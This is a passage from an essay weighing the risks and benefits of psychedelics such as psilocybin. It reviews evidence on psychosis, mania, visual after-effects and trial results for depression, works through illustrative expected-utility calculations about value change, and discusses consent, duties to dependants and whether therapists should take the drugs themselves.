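Other surveys count only people who have already had trouble, so their figures don't measure the risk of an ordinary trip. In 2016 Theresa Carbonaro and colleagues asked 1,993 people about their worst experience on psilocybin. For 39 per cent, it was among the five most challenging experiences of their lives, and 11 per cent had put themselves or others at risk of physical harm, yet 84 per cent said they had benefited from it. *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs* reports that, among 608 people who joined the study because they had lasting difficulties, about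 a third had problems for over a year.

### Visual after-effects

Some users still see trails, afterimages or unusually intense colours after the drug has worn off. Doctors diagnose hallucinogen persisting perception disorder (HPPD) only if these effects cause distress or make everyday life harder. *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms* reports a survey of 654 volunteers before and after a planned psychedelic experience. Four weeks afterwards, over 30 per cent reported such effects, but fewer than 1 per cent found them distressing.

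*Characterising the clinical associations of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder* identified 25,778 people with the diagnosis in an international network of health records. That many cases could come from 100,000 users or from 50 million, so the count alone isn't enough to estimate one user's risk. The disorder can also follow supervised treatment. Kéri mentions one case in EPISODE, a recent trial of psilocybin for depression.

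### Psychosis and mania

Psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, is among the most serious harms people fear from psychedelics. According to Kéri, large American population surveys have generally found no association between ever having used a classic psychedelic and psychotic symptoms. Hospital records give a different impression. In 2024 Daniel Myran and colleagues examined how many people in Ontario developed schizophrenia or a related disorder within three years of visiting an emergency department because of hallucinogens. *Hospital-based care for hallucinogens and risk of mania and bipolar disorder* (2025) did the same for mania, a state of extreme energy and poor judgement, in 7,285 people who had visited an emergency department or been admitted to hospital because of hallucinogens.

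*Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis* (Sabé, Sulstarova and colleagues, 2024) combined nine studies of psychotic symptoms that lasted more than 48 hours after a person took a psychedelic or MDMA.

| People counted | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users in population studies | Psychosis for over 48 hours | 0.002% |
| Participants in trials without a control group | Same | 0.2% |
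| Participants in randomised trials | Same | 0.6% |
| Participants in uncontrolled trials that included people with schizophrenia | Same | 3.8% |
| Emergency patients in Ontario | Schizophrenia or a related disorder within three years | 4% |
| General population of Ontario | Same | 0.15% |
| Emergency and hospital patients in Ontario | Mania needing acute care within three years | 1.43% |
| People of the same age and sex in Ontario | Same | 0.06% |

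The surveys and the hospital studies can both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people take a psychedelic and 100 of them end up in an emergency department. At a rate of 4 per cent, 4 of those 100 develop schizophrenia or a related disorder. If the other 99,900 have the same risk as the general population, about 150 of them develop one too. A survey could easily miss the difference between these 154 cases and the 150 expected without any drug, especially since people with severe psychosis are less likely to answer.

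The hospital figures may also overstate the drug's effect. People who are already becoming manic may take more drugs, and hospital codes for hallucinogens can cover substances other than classic psychedelics. Patients were about 25 times as likely as other people to develop mania, but about 6 times as likely after the researchers adjusted for differences such as earlier treatment for mental illness and drug use. That is still a serious difference, but it applies to people whose experience went badly enough for them to need care.

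The low rate in population studies isn't reliable either. It is 300 times lower than the rate in randomised trials, even though modern trials choose their participants carefully. A likely reason is that trial staff check every participant, while a population study may include only cases that reach a doctor. Sabé and colleagues judge most of their evidence to be low quality, so none of the first four rates should decide the matter for someone with a family history of psychosis.

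### Why the rates differ, and who is at higher risk

Trials of psychedelics usually exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder. Participants take a known dose in a quiet room, with someone trained to help them. Kéri reports that persistent psychosis hasn't emerged in recent trials, but warns that this can't show that the drugs are safe for the people excluded.

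People choose whether to answer a survey, which can bias its results. Suppose that 10 per cent of users have had a lasting difficulty and are three times as likely as other users to answer a survey about psychedelics. The survey would then find a rate of 25 per cent, because 30 of them would answer for every 90 other users. Enthusiasts may also be keen to answer, which would push the rate down. The Americans whom Olofsson and colleagues recruited for a survey on other subjects are therefore the best of these groups for estimating how often ordinary users have serious difficulties. But they too reported their history from memory, and the survey may have missed people whom a drug had made very ill.

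Studies of emergency patients sample people for whom something has already gone wrong. Their figures can help someone who has just had a frightening reaction decide whether to see a doctor. Someone who hasn't yet taken the drug first needs to know how likely they are to become such a patient.

A personal or family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder is the clearest reason to avoid psychedelics. In a two-month study that Kéri describes, manic symptoms depended on whether users had a history of schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder, though few participants had such a history. Heart disease also adds risk because psychedelics raise blood pressure. High doses and a lack of company or support make difficult experiences worse. Younger people and those with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis were more likely to report visual after-effects.

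Childhood adversity is another warning sign. Olofsson and colleagues found that people who reported at least four kinds of abuse or family trouble had 2.84 times the odds of psychedelic-related difficulties of people who reported none. If 6 per cent of those who reported none had such difficulties, about 15 per cent of those who reported four or more would. The association doesn't prove that adversity makes the drug more dangerous, since unhappy people may take it in worse circumstances. But someone with such a childhood has reason to expect a higher risk than average, though they may also have more to gain from a treatment that works.

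### What patients gain in trials

The best evidence of benefit comes from people with depression. Two phase 3 trials, the large trials companies run before seeking approval, tested Compass Pathways' psilocybin in people whose depression had resisted other treatments. Kéri reports that after six weeks these patients had improved by 3.6 to 3.8 points more than the comparison groups on a 60-point scale. The second trial had nearly 600 participants, according to Pinching (2026), in *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*. BioSpace's *Compass to submit psilocybin depression drug for approval imminently after stock wobbles* reports that 39 per cent of those given two doses had a clinically meaningful improvement by week six, and that their response lasted until week 26. Some patients in the comparison group will have improved too, so fewer than 39 per cent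 are likely to have improved because of psilocybin.

Companies testing LSD have also reported success. BioSpace's *Deep dive* describes positive phase 3 trials in depression and in anxiety. But EPISODE missed its main target, because 25 mg of psilocybin did not produce significantly more responses than nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, after six weeks. Compass supplied its own figures and had not published full peer-reviewed reports when Kéri finished searching. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* reports that Compass has since completed its application to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency has not yet approved any classic psychedelic.

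Patients in psychedelic trials can usually tell whether they have taken the drug, and those who realise they haven't may be disappointed. Both effects widen the gap in results between the drug and control groups. Kéri cites an analysis that tried to correct for this by comparing psychedelic trials with antidepressant trials in which patients also knew what they were taking. It found no significant difference in how well the two treatments relieved depression. The comparison is indirect, but it gives a depressed person a reason to consider an ordinary antidepressant first if it is easier to get and less likely to change their values.

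A healthy person can't use any of these figures to estimate their own gain, because someone who isn't depressed has no depression score to lower.

### A full calculation

Suppose a healthy person expects to live another 40 years and is considering a single dose. One unit is the value their present utility function assigns to one more ordinary year of life. All the numbers are invented.

The person thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the drug will improve every later year by 0.05. They value what they might learn at 0.1 and the experience itself at 0.02, or about a week of ordinary life. They think there is a 0.005 chance of a lasting harm that would make every later year worse by 0.3. Other downsides, such as money, time and a few unpleasant hours, come to 0.02.

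| Item | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | 0.3 × 0.05 × 40 | +0.60 |
| Useful information | | +0.10 |
| The experience itself | | +0.02 |
| Lasting harm | 0.005 × 0.3 × 40 | −0.06 |
| Other costs | | −0.02 |
| Balance | | +0.64 |

So far the drug is worth about eight months of ordinary life. Now suppose that it might also change the person's values so much that, by their present standards, each later year would be worth 0.5 less. Over 40 years this is a loss of 20. If the change has probability p, the balance becomes

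0.64 − 20p,

which is negative once p is above 0.032, or 3.2 per cent. A trial in which nobody among 60 people changed so drastically could not rule out a rate this high.

The next table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Balance before value change | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 3.2% |
| Chance of improvement is 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.2% |
| Improvement lasts one year | 0.055 | 0.3% |
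| Chance of lasting harm is 5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Value change costs only 0.05 a year | 0.64 | 32% |
| Improvement lasts one year and chance of lasting harm is 2% | −0.125 | Refuse in any case |

The result depends most on how long the improvement lasts. The example assumes 40 years, but the latest results from the Compass trials extend only to 26 weeks. If the benefit fades after a year, most of the remaining value comes from the 0.1 for information, and without that the person should refuse. Anyone making this calculation should therefore put more effort into estimating how long the benefit lasts than into estimating the exact value of the experience itself.

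The limit of 32 per cent in the table explains why people can accept many small shifts in their values. If a shift loses 0.05 units a year, the total loss is only 2 units, so even a one-in-four chance of the shift leaves a net benefit of 0.14 units. A drastic change can matter more than a slight one even if it is rarer.

An agent that values only felt wellbeing, and faces the same gains and harms, doesn't subtract the 20. As long as its changed self would feel just as good, it should take the drug even if p is 1. Its main worries are lasting anxiety, depression and psychosis.

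The result is very different for someone devoted to a cause. Let the unit now be one ordinary year of their work for it. Feeling better has value only if it improves that work, so suppose the lasting improvement adds 0.01 a year instead of 0.05. Its expected value is then 0.3 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.12. If the information and the experience are worth nothing to the cause and the costs are as before, the balance is 0.04. Abandoning the cause would lose all 40 years, so the highest acceptable probability of abandoning it is 0.04 / 40, or 0.1 per cent. A trial would need about 3,000 participants and no cases to rule out a higher rate with reasonable confidence.

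This person should also consider what would happen without them, and without the drug. If colleagues would make up 90 per cent of the lost work, the loss from abandoning the cause falls from 40 to 4, and the limit rises to 1 per cent. The person might also abandon the cause without taking the drug. Suppose that exhaustion gives them a 10 per cent chance of leaving now, and that a treatment would reduce their total chance of leaving to 8 per cent, including the risk that it changes their values. The treatment would then prevent a loss of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 on average, so avoiding it would threaten the cause more than taking it.

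### Leaving alone what one doesn't understand

The cautious commenter in the LessWrong thread would reject this calculation, arguing that if the mind is fragile and nobody understands it, the list of harms is probably incomplete and we should leave the mind alone. This is partly right, because a random change to a working machine is more likely to break it than to improve it. We therefore can't assume that a drug's unknown benefits and harms cancel out.

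We can include this worry in the sum. An unlisted harm as bad as the listed one would cost 12 units over 40 years. If the risk of value change is negligible, the balance of 0.64 stays positive as long as the probability of such a harm is below about 5.3 per cent. Someone who thinks the probability is higher should refuse, but they need a reason to think so. People have used psilocybin for a long time, and the population surveys make a common severe harm unlikely. We can know how often a procedure goes wrong without knowing how it works, as doctors did with anaesthetics. The worry is more serious for a new compound, or for microdosing over years. Some psychedelics stimulate a serotonin receptor through which certain other drugs damage heart valves, and Kéri finds that nobody has established whether long-term microdosing is safe for the valves.

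In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg make the cautious argument more precise. They suggest asking, of any proposed improvement to a human ability, why people haven't already evolved to have it. If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, so that a trait that was once useful no longer is. What helped our ancestors reproduce may differ from what we value. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, even though it would have been useful.

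This heuristic counts against the claim that tiny doses of LSD make healthy people more creative and attentive without drawbacks, since both abilities would have helped our ancestors. It is a weaker argument against using psilocybin for depression. Constant vigilance may have kept people alive among predators, but it only exhausts someone in a safe city. Even if vigilance still helped people to have children, a person might reasonably prefer to be happier. And natural selection could hardly have produced a brief loosening of beliefs timed to a therapy session. These points remove one reason to expect the treatment to fail, but they don't show that it works.

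In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord gave the other side a way to detect status quo bias, which leads some people to prefer things as they are merely because they are that way. They suggest that anyone who opposes increasing some quality should consider decreasing it. If both changes seem bad, the person should explain why the present amount happens to be the best. This bias may also affect views on drug laws, as *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* argues from a study of 13 common substances.

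Suppose a man refuses a drug because it might make him slightly more open to new ideas, and would also refuse one that made him slightly less open. He might have a good reason, such as that his work needs his exact mixture of curiosity and stubbornness. If he has none, he should suspect that he is simply attached to his present level of openness.

The test gives a different result for values. A strict maximiser usually has reason to refuse a change to its utility function in either direction, because refusing preserves its current goals, and this needn't involve any bias. Goal preservation doesn't explain refusing a change in mood or ability, so a maximiser who refuses to become more cheerful needs another reason.

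Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. Suppose an illness is about to make a woman gloomier, and a treatment would exactly offset it. She would presumably take the treatment. Years later the illness disappears by itself, leaving her more cheerful than she was at the start. If she wouldn't then take a second drug to bring her mood back down, she has no special reason to treat her original mood as the right one. She should answer this question before taking anything, in case the treatment changes the values she judges by.

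Even if she concludes that more cheerfulness would be good, she may still be right to refuse psilocybin. The reversal test is for judging whether a different level of some quality would be better, assuming one could choose that level directly. Taking the drug gives her only a chance of reaching that level, along with a small chance of psychosis or lasting anxiety. A person with a close relative who has schizophrenia could pass both tests and still have good reason to look for another treatment.

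## Duties to others and consent to being changed

If a person at higher risk of psychosis has young children, a bad outcome would also harm the children, who have no say in the decision. So far, this report has considered other people only as far as the agent cares about them. But most of us think that we owe some things to other people regardless of what we want, and that nobody may alter another person's mind without permission.

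### When the utility function counts everyone

Suppose a doctor's utility function counts everyone's welfare equally, including her own. She works for a charity and expects the rest of her career to bring other people 100 units of welfare. A retreat would bring her 2 units, but there is a 5 per cent chance that she would come back wanting only to paint, and would give up medicine. The expected loss to her patients is 5 units, a net loss of 3, so she should stay at home. If she counted only her own welfare, she would go. Her patients depend on her commitment as much as on her training, and it would be careless to risk either for a small private gain.

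The risk may be worth taking if her present values are wrong. Suppose she gives no weight to the suffering of farm animals, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is a serious moral mistake. If it is, the retreat has a 50 per cent chance of making her see it, which would do 80 units of good. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 4. But if she is right about animals, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the retreat will convince her otherwise and that she will divert 80 units' worth of help from her patients. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 80 = 3.6, so the net moral gain is only 0.4. An experience that can correct moral errors can also create them, and because she is probably right already, even a small chance of being misled cancels most of the expected gain.

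*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* argues for psychedelics as a voluntary aid to moral improvement. The drugs, combined with psychotherapy or a spiritual practice, may help people take to heart what many would regard as genuine moral insights, while leaving them free to examine the reasons. People who do examine the reasons should be less likely to adopt a mistaken moral view. But the trial evidence that psilocybin makes people care more about others is doubtful, so the doctor can't assume a large gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Cashman and Cushman's related suggestion that people often learn valuable lessons from their moral failures, although nobody should fail on purpose. Similarly, someone who became kinder after a frightening trip may be grateful for it without having had a good reason to seek it.

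Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, discuss an effective altruist who could work in finance and donate millions. The job might make them miserable or end their commitment to giving. It might also convince them that they need to spend more on themselves to stay productive, and they can't be sure beforehand whether that conclusion would be correct or just an excuse. A summer internship would help, but Sebo and Paul point out that a trial realistic enough to be informative may already start to change the person.

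The objection that present preferences have no special claim is especially difficult for someone who aims to be impartial. Sebo and Paul therefore consider giving the future banker's preferences equal weight.

But an impartial utility function already counts the banker's satisfaction as part of one person's welfare. If the banker would enjoy a yacht, that is a small reason to buy one. It doesn't follow that the banker should have a say in how much poor people matter. Giving the banker a say would be reasonable if the banker had learned something about morality, but not if the banker had merely picked up a taste for yachts from colleagues.

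It is also unclear which future preferences should count. Sebo and Paul imagine someone who would prefer law after becoming an academic, finance after becoming a lawyer, and academia after becoming a banker. If the person considers only the preferences each choice would produce, every career gives them a reason to choose a different one. Considering every possible preference, including other people's, avoids this problem but makes the decision far more complicated. It also gives the person's later self no more claim to a say than a stranger has.

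Impartial maximising has the more disturbing consequence that it can favour drugging people without their consent. Suppose the doctor could secretly put psilocybin in a selfish banker's drink. There is a 10 per cent chance that he would then give away money that does 100 units of good, and the experience itself would do him 2 units of harm. The expected gain is 8, yet drugging him would be a serious wrong. She could assign a disutility of 50 to drugging someone without consent, but a large enough gain would still outweigh it. If she thinks no gain could justify it, she must exclude the act before she compares expected utilities.

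### Promises and dependants

Suppose a father has promised to pay his daughter's university fees. A retreat is worth 2 to him, but there is a 10 per cent chance that he will return believing that money and degrees are worthless, and refuse to pay. His daughter would then lose 40, so the expected loss is 4 and he should not go. If he can first put the fees in a trust at a loss of 0.5, the retreat has a net value of 1.5 and he can go.

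The daughter can release her father from his promise, but he can't release himself by ceasing to care about it. She planned her life around it, even if he now sincerely feels that a different man made it. A bank likewise lends to a company expecting it to repay the loan even if its directors change.

We can't require him to avoid every risk of breaking his promise, because then he couldn't drive to work. A more reasonable duty is to take precautions so that he will keep it even if he stops wanting to. Similarly, a mother of small children has a duty to arrange for another adult to look after them during her psychedelic session, and for somebody to take over if she is unwell afterwards. Her duties may also give her a reason to have the treatment. If depression keeps her in bed most mornings, her children would gain a great deal if she recovered.

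A spouse has a weaker claim. Someone who shares their partner's religion can't expect to veto every experience that might weaken the partner's faith. But they have usually made plans around the marriage, so they should hear about the retreat early enough to object or prepare.

### Whether a patient can consent

A doctor who gives someone a psychedelic needs that person's informed consent. This normally means that the patient chooses freely, has adequate knowledge of the treatment and can reason about it. If patients can't know beforehand what the experience will be like, or what they will value after it, their knowledge may not be adequate.

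In 2020 the bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued that patients should receive much more information about psilocybin than about ordinary psychiatric drugs. According to their summary on a BMJ blog, patients should hear about possible changes in their personality and values, risks to their mental health, and whether a therapist might touch them if they became very anxious. *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, a policy paper from the European Psychiatric Association, also calls for a more thorough consent process. Smith and Sisti accept that patients can't fully imagine the experience, but point out that people validly agree to marry, move house or start psychotherapy without being able to imagine the results.

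Jacobs thinks that more information solves only part of the problem. A fuller consent process may protect patients from having things done to them without permission. But consent should also help patients choose in line with their values, and he argues that they can't do so without access to the relevant facts.

Villiger thinks patients can often consent to psychedelic therapy, but he rejects Smith and Sisti's comparisons with entering a relationship and moving to a new city. A couple get to know each other gradually and can separate at any stage, and someone who dislikes a new city can move back. A single psychedelic session may change a person in ways that are hard to undo, and once it has begun, therapists usually advise patients to surrender to it.

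Villiger's own argument resembles McKinnon's about gender transition. A severely depressed woman wants to stop seeing the world as she does. If trials show that a treatment often helps and seldom does serious harm, she has good reason to accept it, even if she can't imagine what it will be like. Villiger contrasts her with Paul's example of a blind saxophonist considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist has built a life he loves around touch and sound, so the change threatens something he values.

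To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the woman's life is worth 2 to her as it is. Psilocybin has a 0.45 chance of raising this to some value x that she can't imagine, a 0.54 chance of changing nothing and a 0.01 chance of lowering it to −5. Its expected utility is 0.45x + 1.03, which is more than 2 if x is above about 2.2. So she can accept the drug knowing only that recovery would be noticeably better than depression.

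If an antidepressant offers a 0.4 chance of a life worth 6, and otherwise leaves her at 2, its expected utility is 3.6. Psilocybin is now the better choice only if x is above about 5.7. To compare the two treatments, she needs a much closer estimate of x, which Paul says she can't know. Villiger's argument is therefore strongest for patients whom other treatments have failed. It also relies on favourable results from small, carefully supervised trials, and the later EPISODE trial did not meet its main target.

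Villiger accepts that the argument may not cover people who take psilocybin to stop smoking, since many of them are not deeply unhappy with their lives. In one study of such patients, many said afterwards that quitting was among the least important results of the treatment. He infers that they probably had little idea beforehand of what the treatment would mean for them. But they may have understood the risks well enough and been pleasantly surprised. If only people who were deeply unhappy with their lives could consent, the contented volunteers in the early Johns Hopkins studies could not have consented either, which is hard to believe.

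*Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?* (Kious, Peterson and McGuire, 2024) avoids this problem by arguing that consent requires neither full understanding nor ideal rationality. If it did, patients could not consent to an amputation, a brain implant for Parkinson's disease or even ordinary antidepressants, because nobody knows exactly what life will be like after those either. A patient without enough evidence to decide between two options can still pick one, and that choice is arational (not based on decisive reasons) rather than irrational.

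They also doubt that psychedelic experiences are transformative in any special sense. Every experience teaches us what it is like, and a novel or a conversation with a stranger can start a change in someone's values. They conclude that transformation is a matter of degree, and that the concept may therefore mark no useful distinction. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because differences of degree can matter a great deal. Blood alcohol is also a matter of degree, but we treat a driver who has had one glass of wine differently from one who has had ten. A doctor should say more about value change when it is more likely or more drastic.

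Kious and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes a new diabetes drug without knowing that the whole supply contains a toxin. The patient's consent is still valid, because the doctor told him everything she reasonably could. The example shows that consent can be valid even when neither doctor nor patient knows about a risk. But doctors already know that psychedelics may change people's values, so they can't call this unforeseeable and leave it out when they ask for consent.

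One of the three says they never want to take a psychedelic, largely because they like their present values and don't want them to change in the ways they expect. pwno refuses for the same reason. This reason shows why consent and rational choice are separate questions, since a patient can validly agree to a treatment that a strict maximiser with the same values would decline.

### Whether agency continues after the session

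Like Kähönen, Caporuscio thinks that the session usually brings only an epiphany, and that lasting change depends on what the patient does afterwards, while sober (*Transient or transformative?*, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2026). On this view, the person who signs the consent form is continuous enough with the person who later changes their life for the consent to be meaningful.

Some testimony supports her. Retreat participants whom Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues interviewed said they had felt capable of deciding to take the drug, partly because they had looked for information beforehand. Several felt better able to make changes in their lives afterwards, which suggests that they still had to make them. But the man who found alcohol "irrelevant" after one session doesn't seem to have needed months of effort.

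Gandhi also has a clear head when he decides whether to take a second pill, but the first has already changed what he cares about. Similarly, if a session changes a patient's values, the patient's later choices are still their own, but the earlier self would not have approved of them. The patient may also be unusually open to other people's influence for a time. *Systems-based psychiatry* warns that outside influences can then more easily shape how a patient thinks and behaves, and concludes that consent procedures that focus on immediate physical risks are not enough.

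Caporuscio's argument does mean that the original consent can cover less. A patient who can stop, reconsider and ask for help after the session needs to foresee less than one whom the drug would change completely overnight. The therapist can give the patient a practical chance to reconsider by asking again, a few weeks later, whether they still want to continue in the same direction.

The patient may be unable to weigh decisions properly during the session, so therapist and patient should agree on touch in advance. If the patient has agreed to have their hand held but pulls away, the therapist should let go. If the patient refused touch beforehand but asks for a hug during the session, the therapist has reason to keep to the earlier agreement.

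### Approval after the fact

People who urge a mind-altering experience on someone often expect that person to thank them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". According to Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), a nudge passes this test only if the person is happy with both the decision and the method of influence, once they know what that method was.

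The test works well when people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a signpost helps a traveller. It can also work when someone wants to save money but keeps giving in to temptation. But in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) recognises that the test becomes ambiguous when people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or when a nudge creates the preference by which they judge it. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that this happens with transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever choice they made. They suggest that comparing people's welfare may settle some of these cases, though it is doubtful whether such different lives can be measured on a common scale.

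In a disturbing example from Pettigrew, a man is firmly against adopting a child because he loves his friends and his work at a club for disabled adults. His government wants more people to adopt, so it uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. The nudge passes the test, but it plainly violates his autonomy.

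The man's gladness, like Deborah's about her child, is weak evidence even that he is better off. Suppose that 95 per cent of people would approve after an adoption that improved their lives, and 90 per cent after one that made them worse. If someone thought the two outcomes equally likely, learning that the man approves should raise their credence in the improvement only from 0.50 to about 0.51. His disapproval would be much stronger evidence that his life had got worse.

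Even conclusive evidence that a person is better off would not justify changing him without his consent. If a burglar steals a man's whisky and the man gives up drinking as a result, he may be grateful, but the burglar still had no right to take it.

Pettigrew asks whether a better test is available but doesn't propose one. A promising test is whether the person gave permission in advance, since the intervention can't have produced that permission. Requiring it in every case would be too strict, since we don't need permission to recommend a novel or argue with a friend about politics. A person can consider an argument and reject it, whereas a drug or a subliminal message may change them without giving them a reason. We could therefore allow people to persuade one another with evidence and argument, and require informed permission for any other means.

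This rule would have protected the man from the subliminal messages, and it forbids drugging the banker. It allows aspiration, because a person can ask others to help them acquire new values. It doesn't prevent people from agreeing to something foolish.

### Friends, therapists and employers

By this rule, a friend may describe what psilocybin did for them and lend someone a book about it. They should also mention the people they know who had a bad time. "You'll thank me afterwards" is a weak argument, because the drug itself may cause the gratitude. Past users may also be more enthusiastic than the evidence warrants. *Psychedelic researchers’ own experiences of psychedelic substances* found that, among the researchers surveyed, greater use of classic psychedelics was associated with more favourable views of the drugs' potential to transform people and society. Their own use didn't predict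 their views on treating psychiatric conditions, where there is more evidence. The drugs may have changed the researchers' opinions, or those who were already enthusiastic may have been keener to try them.

A therapist has more power than a friend, because patients depend on therapists and may be desperate to recover. *Ethical Issues and Recommendations in Psychedelic Research and Practice*, a review of the literature, reports worries that media hype gives patients unrealistic hopes and that enthusiastic researchers pressure them to take part. *Chaplains in Psychedelic Assisted Therapy* says that when participants have doubts, chaplains must respect their autonomy and not coerce them. A therapist should be just as restrained after the session. If a patient has had a vision of living alone by the sea, the therapist shouldn't tell her that it means she ought to leave her husband.

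Employers can pressure people without saying anything false. Suppose a company pays for its managers to attend an ayahuasca retreat, hoping that they will return more devoted to their work. If it succeeds, the managers will approve afterwards because they will care more about the company. Hesitant managers may agree to go only because they fear missing a promotion. If so, their consent is not free, however much they know about ayahuasca. The company could reduce the pressure by having an outside organiser handle bookings and never learning who went.

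### Whether therapists should take the drug themselves

Some training programmes for psychedelic therapists include a psychedelic experience. The usual argument for this is the title of a 2026 study of psychologists' views in Australia, *You can only take your clients as far as you've been yourself*. If nobody can understand a psychedelic experience without having had one, a therapist who has never had one may not understand what a patient is going through.

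In *Can psychedelics turn therapists into vampires?*, Krüger and Schenberg (2026) imagine a therapist trying to decide whether to take a psychedelic. She consults surveys, brain scans and her colleagues' opinions, but cannot learn from them what the experience would be like for her. Krüger and Schenberg conclude that training programmes should neither require nor forbid the experience. Like Paul, they think each therapist must decide whether to accept whatever it may reveal. Emmerich and Humphries reached a similar position in *Is the Requirement for First-Person Experience of Psychedelic Drugs a Justified Component* (2023). They found a requirement illegitimate without stronger evidence that it improves training, but thought programmes might permit the experience for trainees who want it.

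According to Krüger and Schenberg, no study has shown that therapists who have taken psychedelics get better results. A training programme could test this with trainees who already want the experience. It could randomly assign some to take the drug before treating their first patients and the rest to wait until afterwards, then compare how well the patients do.

Evidence about what patients want is mixed. Krüger and Schenberg cite an online survey in which people with symptoms of depression thought it more important for a psychedelic guide to have taken psychedelics than for a cognitive behavioural therapist to have had that kind of therapy. But in *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics*, an interview study of people joining depression trials, only one participant, who had used psychedelics before, wanted a guide who had also taken them.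 The others mostly hoped for a professional and supportive setting.

First-hand experience could also mislead a therapist. Someone who felt blissfully at one with the universe may have little idea what a terrified patient is feeling, but be confident that they understand. A therapist who has just had a wonderful trip may also be too enthusiastic to describe the risks fairly, so some ethicists recommend a waiting period before the therapist treats anyone.

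A requirement to take the drug would exclude trainees whose family history makes it dangerous, and others who want to keep their present values, as one of Kious and colleagues does. It would also weaken consent, because a trainee who has already paid the fees and left another job would find it hard to refuse.

Even an optional session can involve some pressure. Schenberg led a training course in Brazil in which most trainees chose to join an ayahuasca ceremony. They may all have wanted to, but a hesitant trainee in such a group might worry about seeming timid or uncommitted. A programme can make refusal easier by offering the ceremony after awarding the qualification and by withholding attendees' names from potential employers.
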